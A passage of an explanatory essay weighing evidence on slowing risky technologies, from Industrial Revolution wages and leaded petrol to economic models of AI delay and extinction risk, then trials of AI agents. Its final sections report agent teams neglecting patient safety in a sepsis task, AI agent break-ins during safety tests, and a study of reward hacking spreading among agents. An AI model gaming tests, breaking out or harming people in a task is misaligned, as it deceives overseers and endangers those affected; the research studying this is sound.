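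For policy, the reason wages lagged matters more than the exact size of the gap. Acemoglu and Johnson blame automation that created no new tasks for workers, and workers' lack of power. Allen argues that new technology increased the demand for capital, so profits rose, owners invested them, and wages caught up once there was enough capital. His explanation doesn't depend on workers gaining unions or votes. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes the lag to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down. *Considering the counterfactual* (Crafts and Mills, 2023) estimates that England's population could grow by 0.4% a year without lowering wages before 1760, and by 1.5% afterwards. Its simulations suggest that the same surge in population would have been catastrophic for wages in an earlier age, which would mean that industrialisation protected workers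 from a much worse outcome.

Votes and unions can hardly have started the rise in wages. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but they date the wide spread of new tasks to after 1850, and most working men could not vote until later still. Votes and unions may have kept wages rising, and they surely helped to get young children out of factories.

Not every country had a long pause in wage growth. *Industrialization and the Return to Labor*, by Becker and Hornung, covers unskilled wages in 667 places in Prussia. In coal-rich regions, these wages began to rise when industrialisation sped up in the 1850s.

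Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, adds bad harvests and debts from the Napoleonic Wars to the list of causes, and concludes that Britain's history gives no reason to slow AI. That goes too far, because if wages grew slowly due to slow productivity growth, at less than 0.4% a year before 1830, then Britain's experience doesn't show what happens when a technology raises productivity quickly by replacing people. Crafts's correction removes a precedent that pessimists often cite but doesn't provide one for optimists, and he advises economists who want an example of such a technology to look elsewhere.

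### Whether anyone can steer invention

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from this history that societies can choose technologies that help workers over ones that replace them. Scott Morton (2024), reviewing their book in *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, describes its thesis as radical: innovation often benefits elites while making conditions worse for workers. Scott Morton adds that Acemoglu and Johnson think governance rather than competition decides whether technology benefits society. Other reviewers attack the book's evidence.

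The economics writer Noah Smith, in a *Book review* on his blog Noahpinion, accuses Acemoglu and Johnson of picking odd cases. They include artificial fertiliser among inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity, because its chemistry also led to poison gas in the First World War. By common estimates, that fertiliser feeds about half of humanity. They also blame textile machines for Britain's stagnant wages, but Chinese garment workers used later versions of those machines while their pay soared. The fertiliser example is indefensible. Smith's Chinese example is less damaging than he thinks, since Acemoglu and Johnson hold that the same machine can help or hurt workers depending on the conditions in which it is used.

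Smith's better objection is that the book has no example of a union or government pushing a company to choose a different technology for the sake of its workers. The nearest case is from the 1960s, when American unions insisted that employers train union members to use new machines. That changed who benefited from the machines but not which machines anyone invented.

It is also hard to predict a technology's effects. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo linked industrial robots to lower employment and wages in the United States, but Smith lists later studies from Spain, Japan, Canada and elsewhere in which employers with more robots hired more people. Some of those employers may have taken business from rivals who then cut jobs. Since economists disagree about robots already in use, officials are unlikely to do better at judging future machines. Reason's reviewer asks how a planner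 could have known to encourage Airbnb, which the book praises, and discourage the staff-scheduling software Kronos, which it condemns.

Some critics question the word "choice". Sarewitz (2023) argues that technologies large enough to affect wages emerge from a tangle of institutions, interests and beliefs, and that nobody chooses them in the ordinary sense. In its review, the Cato Institute asks who gets to decide what benefits "society as a whole". It also disputes the history, citing the historian Emma Griffin's finding that early industrial jobs put food on working families' tables. Acemoglu and Johnson cite Griffin too, for the compatible finding that a man's higher wages did not always reach his wife and children.

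The economist Joshua Gans admires Acemoglu and Johnson's history but doubts their forecast in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* They expect much "so-so automation", which replaces workers without raising productivity much, as self-checkout machines do. Gans replies that changing a business to use AI is so troublesome that companies will do it only for large gains. AI agents that can finish a week of skilled work make that reply stronger than when he wrote it. They also make the weavers' experience more relevant, because a machine that does a job well is a greater threat to the people who do that job.

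The more modest claim in *Power and Progress* holds up. Total gains can coexist with losses that last for the rest of a person's working life. Nobody in the dispute denies that the weavers were ruined, and Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers devastating. The evidence that British workers in general gained nothing for a century is much weaker. The proposal to steer invention towards workers remains largely untested. Smith suggests taxing income from capital to subsidise wages, which needs less foresight and would give employers a reason to look for technologies that make workers worth hiring.

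Governments have had more success at steering technology away from specific, measurable harms. The catalytic converter is one example, and it also helped to get rid of leaded petrol, which governments had tolerated for half a century.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power and can damage the engine. Physicians had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that lead dust from exhausts could collect along busy roads and endanger the public. Sales of the leaded fuel began in February 1923.

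The next warning, which was harder to ignore, came in October 1924, when five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. At about this time the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson described Collingridge's dilemma, 55 years before Collingridge's book. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

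A committee of experts then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might do harm and asked for public funding for further research, which Congress did not provide. For the next four decades, scientists paid by the lead and car industries did most of the research, and they treated the lack of proven harm to the public as proof of safety.

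In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no ties to the industry, estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The Environmental Protection Agency began to restrict leaded petrol in 1973, both to protect health and because lead ruins catalytic converters. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

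Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022) that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points through exposure to lead from petrol. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, and nearly 6 among those born in the late 1960s. The researchers inferred these losses by reconstructing past exposure from blood tests and petrol use, then applying the link between lead and IQ that other studies had found in children. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year, a figure that depends on even more assumptions.

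Leaded petrol is strong evidence against assuming that people will manage a known danger in time. It is weaker evidence for banning new technologies in general, because regulators in 1925 had unusually good grounds for suspicion. Everyone agreed that the substance was a poison, and engineers already knew that alcohol could also reduce knocking. The committee recognised what it did not know, but its plan failed because nobody paid for independent research or set a date to review the question.

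### Early warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU agency, has collected many such histories. Its report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained 14 case studies, and a second volume in 2013 added 20 more, including leaded petrol. Asbestos followed the same pattern over an even longer period. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported harm from its dust in 1898, and Britain finally banned it in 1999.

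Authorities do sometimes act on warnings that turn out to be wrong. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms: food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, a blight of American maize, and the swine flu scare of 1976. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against the swine flu epidemic, which never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused some cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. Most of the other 84 cases involved a real risk, a question scientists had not settled, or an alarm that had never led to regulation.

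This is good evidence that critics of regulation often use bad examples. But we can't treat four out of 88 as the rate at which warnings prove false, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints about regulation. Such a list includes only technologies that someone remembers and cares enough to defend, so it would probably omit an invention that investors dropped after an early scare. Their count also depends on how they treated unsettled cases, some of which may yet prove to be false alarms.

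The EEA's main case studies have the opposite bias, because its editors chose them largely from harms that people already recognised. Suppose that experts issue 1,000 warnings about new technologies and 50 prove correct. A historian who studies those 50 disasters will find an early warning in every one, and may conclude that society should have listened. But people at the time faced all 1,000 warnings, and acting on every one would have meant restricting 950 harmless technologies. That might still have been worthwhile if the disasters were terrible enough and the restrictions did little harm, but a collection of disasters can't show whether it was, because it leaves out the false warnings.

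Admirers of progress make a similar mistake when they list feared inventions that turned out well, such as railways and electric light. To learn how far to trust a warning, a historian would have to collect every warning from some past year before knowing the outcomes, then trace what happened in each case, including those where people abandoned the technology.

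## Economic models of when to slow a risky technology

Economists use models to estimate how long people should wait before adopting a risky technology. A collection of past warnings cannot show this, because nobody recorded what people would have lost by waiting. Economists choose figures for the benefits, the risk and how much people learn by waiting, then calculate which policy does the most good.

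### The arithmetic of delay

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A new technology carries a one-time risk of catastrophe, and people can reduce the risk by working on safety before they use it. Delay pays if

(risk before − risk after) × value of the future > years of delay × yearly benefit forgone.

Suppose that waiting lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, that the future is worth 100 years of present welfare, and that people lose 5% of a year's welfare for each year without the technology. The lower risk is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 year of welfare. Each year of delay loses a twentieth of that, so a delay of up to 20 years is worthwhile. If people learn nothing while they wait, the risk stays at 5% and no delay is worthwhile.

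Twenty years is the break-even point for the delay, not the best length. If researchers achieve the whole reduction in risk in two years, the other eighteen postpone the technology's benefits without making it safer.

The formula leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to welfare the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless stream of welfare at today's level is worth only about 33 years of that welfare, and the break-even delay drops below seven years. With no discounting and a million years of human life to protect, the same percentage point would justify waiting 200,000 years. The formula also ignores rivals who refuse to wait and the chance to learn by trying the technology on a small scale.

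### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each using either an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster.

In the model, a disaster is the discovery of harmful uses. Nobody knows whether one is coming, but if it is, it has a fixed chance of arriving each year. Each year without a disaster therefore slightly lowers the probability that one is coming. In the main example, people start by thinking this probability is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

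One reason to adopt a risky technology slowly is that adoption may be hard to reverse. If people could always go back to the old technology, they could adopt the new one at once and drop it when a disaster came. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students. In the example, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology are stuck with it after a disaster, and suffer damage of one to five times their output. A sector should therefore switch only when its extra output today exceeds the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster times the chance of being stuck times the value of everything lost afterwards. The sectors with the least potential damage should switch first, and the others should follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

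Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it can do is large and grows with its power. A more capable technology does more harm when misused, so faster improvement also makes the damage grow faster. And when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If a yearly loss grows at rate g and people discount the future at rate r, the total present value of the losses is 1/(r − g) times the first year's loss. With a 4% discount rate, that multiple is about 71 if the loss grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years with 2.6% growth and almost 60 with 3.8%.

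This finding holds only if the damage is large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output the technology produces there, faster improvement calls for faster adoption instead. Any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

Two features of the model are reasons not to take 40 or 60 years literally. The formula stops working when growth reaches the discount rate, so a model with a 4% discount rate cannot be used for the growth of 10% or 30% a year that some economists consider possible with AI. More importantly, the new technology in the model improves at the same pace whether or not anybody uses it, so waiting reduces output but does not slow progress. Real AI companies pay for research partly out of sales and learn from their customers, so slower adoption would probably slow improvement. The model supports caution about using AI but gives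 little support for stopping research.

Acemoglu and Lensman do give an argument for temporary bans on particular uses. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too early, and sectors sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but governments may lack the information to set these taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely whether to use the technology and the government bans it in the others until a set date. They prove that at least one such policy does better than leaving companies alone, provided that companies ignore part of the damage in every sector.

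All of this assumes that people learn about harm by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the alternative, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

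Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. If people had no way to learn whether it is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. At 28%, full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.12 in the first period. But people would also learn from adoption whether AI is harmful. If they can stop using it when it is, they have a 72% chance of gaining 1 in the second period and otherwise lose nothing. This expected gain of 0.72 outweighs the first-period loss, and adoption is worthwhile at any chance of harm below 40%.

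If people cannot stop using AI once they adopt it, and harm is 28% likely, the best policy is to adopt it in about 43% of the economy. That gives a fair chance of discovering any harm but limits how much of the economy is stuck with AI. Someone who thinks harm is only 20% likely should start with about 67%, although they would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn.

The table gives Gans's general results. Each entry compares the best rate of early adoption with the best rate when people cannot learn anything.

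| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| By waiting or testing in a laboratory | The same | Slower for optimists, the same for pessimists |

Whether caution means waiting or trying therefore depends on what is assumed about learning, and the right assumption differs from harm to harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon. Laboratory tests are less suited to finding out how a new social media algorithm affects people's behaviour because, as Gans points out, the short-term effects may be harmless and the broader ones appear only after release. Learning through use is unsuitable for extinction risks, since nobody would survive to apply the lesson. Gans is mainly concerned with more ordinary harms, such as lost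 jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks.

The case for speed also assumes that people learn more about a technology's harms when it is used more widely. If a trial in a few dozen schools would reveal most of the harm that chatbots do to students, we would learn almost as much from a slow rollout as from a fast one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that later work study experiments in a few sectors.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing designs for a technology, either of which may prove harmful. If the harmful design is well ahead, a government may do better to put more scientists to work on it until its benefits outgrow the harm than to move them to the other design. Gans prefers making companies liable for the damage to banning adoption or research, because a ban removes that option.

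Gans's conclusion assumes that harm stays the same size as the technology improves, and that two successful rounds of research are enough to outweigh it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows with capability, so no amount of improvement is enough to outweigh it. Gans's argument is reasonable for a polluting engine or a biased hiring program, but it has little bearing on AI that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, or on damage that no company could pay for.

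### How much extinction risk is worth taking

Extinction requires a different kind of comparison, because the planner must weigh extra wealth against everybody's lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Chad Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year it runs, and asks when to switch it off.

The calculation uses a dollar value for a year of life. Americans value one at about $250,000, based on the usual figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. The AI should run as long as the growth it adds is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, since ten is the ratio of growth to risk.

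As people grow richer, they value another year of life more and another dollar less. How fast this happens depends on the utility function, a formula that relates consumption to well-being. Economists write γ (gamma) for the function's curvature, which measures how quickly extra money loses value.

With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. A year of life is worth 6 + ln c years of consumption, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches ten only when people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, by which time the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%.

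With γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. A year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches ten when people are only 57% richer. The AI should run for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

This is why it matters so much whether utility is bounded (has an upper limit). Enough wealth can compensate for almost any risk of extinction if utility is unbounded, but if it is bounded, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of utility.

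The size of the risk matters just as much. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the stopping point comes when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so nobody should switch the AI on, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones describes both risk figures as completely made up.

In a second model the risk comes all at once, when people first deploy the AI, and the planner chooses between using it forever and never using it. With γ = 2 the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Immediate infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%. It would lift well-being from 6 to 7, which is worth a risk of one in seven, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of that gain, and this halves the acceptable risk.

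Longer lives change the result far more than greater wealth, because extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. When Jones gives the distant future much more weight and adds infinite wealth, the figure passes 90%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. That result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because it prevents any recovery, and on that view the acceptable risks are lower.

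Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They assume that very fast growth requires humans to hand over the main decisions to AI, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or develop them later and resist correction. The planner compares this risky option with a safe world that grows by 1.75% a year.

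The table shows the largest immediate extinction risk that a planner should accept in each model. The figures for Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%.

| Curvature (γ) | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: instant infinite wealth | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | – | 0.28% |
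| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | – |

(The 0.28% comes from Growiec and Prettner's own table of results. Their text misprints it as 0.0028%.)

With γ = 2, the two models differ by a factor of several thousand because they place today's people differently on the scale of well-being. Jones sets the scale so that a year of life has the value Americans seem to give it. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at the level of consumption that barely keeps a person alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much, perhaps because Growiec and Prettner measured consumption in dollars and left the minimum at one dollar. With γ = 2, people at that level of consumption already have 99.998% of the well-being that wealth could ever bring, so almost no risk is worth taking to get the rest.

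If people today instead consume 50 times the minimum, the same formulas give an acceptable risk of about 8.8% with γ = 1.5 and 1.1% with γ = 2. These results still support caution, but they allow far more risk than the published figures, under which people would accept almost none.

Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner with γ of 1.5 or 2 should practically never accept the gamble if the risk keeps rising as consumption grows and nobody acts to reduce it. But with γ = 1 and the settings in the table, discounting means the planner should accept the certain extinction of humanity as long as it comes at least 42 years after the AI takes over. Few people would endorse that, which is a good reason to distrust a 3% discount rate for decisions about extinction.

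The choice of γ has slightly better support. Most studies of how individuals save and take financial risks estimate it to be above 1. Jones adds that a γ of 1 or less would make any risk short of certain extinction acceptable in return for infinite wealth, which he finds unappealing. But choices about savings may not show how people would feel about human extinction, and Growiec and Prettner admit that applying this evidence to extinction is unknown territory for economists.

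Bostrom, who warned that a single invention might destroy civilisation, has since made a case for accepting large risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everybody alive today will die without some medical revolution. If success would give a person with 40 years left another 1,400, developing superintelligence raises that person's life expectancy at any risk of death below about 97%. Once Bostrom allows for safety work and discounting, the best plan is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before going further.

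Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. He says that it omits the aim of minimising existential risk, and that anyone who wants the best timetable overall must consider other important factors. The omission is very large because people who fear extinction often do so mainly because it would prevent future generations. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing towards superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. Still, Bostrom's argument is a problem for anyone who supports a long ban on behalf of people alive now, since many of them would die before it ended. Like Jones's highest figures, the argument depends on AI extending human life enormously, which nobody has shown it can do.

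### What a pause does to the race afterwards

The planners in Jones's models can use AI or refuse it but cannot wait for it to become safer. "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", a post that extends Jones's work, adds a six-month pause. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and the AI then brings growth of 30% a year.

In most of the cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays growth. It helps only when extra wealth keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. The post also includes an attempt to find the ideal length of a pause, but according to an August 2025 correction, a coding error caused it to miss some cases in which pausing is worthwhile.

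In these calculations a pause helps only by making AI safer. But the world keeps building computers during a pause, so the next stage of development may go faster once it resumes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how this affects risk. Part of the danger builds up with each month that a risky model exists. A laboratory that resumes with more computing power moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so it spends fewer months exposed at each of them.

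A pause can therefore lower the total risk even if nobody learns anything, contrary to the simple arithmetic of delay. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. A later pause freezes development at a more dangerous model, so from about month 13 onwards, pausing adds more risk than it removes.

The model favours pausing early, but this result depends on the assumption that going through a stage twice as fast doubles the risk per month and halves the number of months, so the total risk from the stage itself stays the same. If hurried developers make disproportionately more mistakes, rapid progress after a pause could cancel the benefit of pausing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has warned that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause very fast progress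 when the agreement ends.

A country or company that pauses alone also risks being overtaken by competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader with a six-month advantage, whom the follower overtakes if the leader pauses alone for more than about 12 months. This figure hardly changes when the period of rapid AI progress lasts 36 months instead of 18, but that is weaker support than it seems, because the model's settings were chosen to produce a catch-up time of 12 months. The safer conclusion is that the size of the lead limits how long one side can pause alone, and that a longer pause needs the rival's agreement.

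### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Matt Clancy, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applies the same kind of reasoning to science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He asks whether a donor should pay to make scientific institutions more productive. Science has made people richer and healthier, but biology may soon let small groups design viruses deadlier than any in nature. Faster science would bring both the benefits and the viruses sooner.

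In the preferred version of Clancy's model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Assuming that new biological dangers do not threaten civilisation itself, they outweigh the benefits only if they kill more than about 0.15% of the world's population each year, which is about 12 million extra deaths in a population of eight billion.

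Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to judge whether the danger is likely to be that large. The tournament had 170 participants, half of them subject experts and half superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered 59 questions alone, then debated them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another debate, and finally showed everyone the other groups' arguments and forecasts. Participants could revise their answers at each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

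These are the median final forecasts that a pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period:

| Type of pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

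The experts and the superforecasters both expected engineered pathogens to become a greater threat than natural ones by the end of the century. But after months of argument, they still disagreed about the worst outcomes. By Clancy's calculations, the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths each year from the new dangers as the superforecasters' do, and 140 times the yearly risk of extinction.

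Only the disagreement about extinction affects whether faster science is worthwhile, because even the experts' figure for deaths is well below 0.15%. If the experts are right about extinction and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, speeding up science is not worthwhile in one version of the model. If the superforecasters are right, it is worthwhile unless the distant future has enormous value. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

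The tournament cannot resolve this. Its prizes for accuracy cover questions about 2024 and 2030, and people who forecast those well may not be good at forecasting an event that has never happened. The organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, which measures how well they know other people's opinions, not how much they know about pandemics.

Faster growth could also make people safer, according to an argument Clancy takes from the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Rich societies spend more on safety, so faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, even if each year of that period were riskier. This holds only if societies spend the money on protection and the protection works.

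None of these figures applies directly to AI. Clancy leaves out the risks of advanced AI because a few large companies set the pace of AI research, rather than the academic institutions the donor would support. The return of 70 to 1 is therefore not evidence that speeding up frontier AI would be a good investment.

### What the models settle

People who disagree about slowing AI should be arguing about the quantities in these models. Some are matters of fact that researchers could find out, such as how much a year of safety work reduces the risk, whether a small trial reveals a harm that would otherwise appear only after a full release, and how hard it is for a school or a bank to stop using AI. Others, such as how much weight to give to people not yet born, are partly moral questions that experiments can't settle.

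The models rely on values they cannot supply, and a modest change in one of those values can reverse the advice. A supporter and an opponent of a ban can therefore each build a respectable model whose output matches their position, and neither should treat that output as independent evidence.

The case for spending money on safety depends less on resolving this uncertainty than the case for or against a ban. At the value of life usually used in the United States, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing that risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. This result still depends on whether anyone knows how to make AI safer with the money.

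## What trials and incidents show about managing today's AI

The economic models depend on figures for how much AI helps people and how far safety work reduces its dangers. Researchers have started to measure both in controlled trials. More evidence comes from a series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026, most of them during the companies' own safety tests.

### Whether AI helps people at work

The best-known trial of AI at work found that it slowed people down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 jobs they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. Because they had defined the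 jobs in advance, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work done with it into more jobs.

In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast a cut of nearly 40%.

This is a strong reason not to rely on what users say about AI's benefits, but it tells us little about today's tools. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on code they knew very well, in projects with strict standards. Earlier trials in easier conditions found large gains. Becker and colleagues cite two in which AI sped up programming exercises by 56% and 21%, though the first exercise was to write a very basic web server, and the training data probably included many of those. They add that less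 experienced workers tend to gain more from AI than experts.

METR, which ran the 2025 trial, began another in August of that year with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. The last column gives the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Trial | Programmers | Time per job with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
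| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The newer results lean towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero effect. They probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back jobs they did not want to do without it. One participant avoided submitting any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. An online reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), suggests speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the programmer, though it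 uses some values deliberately chosen to lean high.

People's refusal to work without AI shows that they value it. But the programmers in the first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

Even when AI makes individuals faster, their employer may gain less. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from the company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the individual gains had lasted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than the gains. The review wrongly says that METR's follow-up left its original estimate essentially unchanged, so its second-hand figures need some caution. The records also don't come from a randomised trial, so they cannot prove that AI caused the extra bugs. Still, somebody has to check what AI writes, and an organisation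 that does not plan for this may simply move work from the writers to the reviewers.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Companies now run agents in teams, and other agents may do much of the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well in a team. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The researchers tried each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first goal required treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, for a total of $108,000, which exceeded the budget of about $100,000. The agents could not meet both goals, so the researchers measured which one they sacrificed.

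Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing its members alone, or even by testing the team on a different task.

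Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams tested the complete program less often, and when they found that it would harm patients they were less likely to fix it. Once the researchers allowed for these differences, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This explanation fits the news task less well. It also relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, which may have been biased because that model had access to each run's outcome.

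The researchers then tried different ways of organising the sepsis teams. The table gives each one's average improvement over an ordinary team across the five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A safety specification, which the manager writes before dividing the work | 15.2 |
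| A safety lead, with power to change any part of the program | 26.4 |
| Both a specification and a lead | 31.8 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Giving one lead agent both the responsibility and the power to act on it worked better, although the lead alone had uneven results with two of the models. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious rather than by getting them to test more. Combining the lead and the specification was the most reliable arrangement in the news task too, but it still left a gap of 8 points with Claude Opus 4.6.

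These scores equate caution with safety, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score while using four times the budget. The experiments are good evidence that clear responsibility changes what a team does, but a hospital would still have to decide how much caution it wanted. The researchers also tested only Claude models.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A team of AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one of its members. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. "Reward hacking" means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead.

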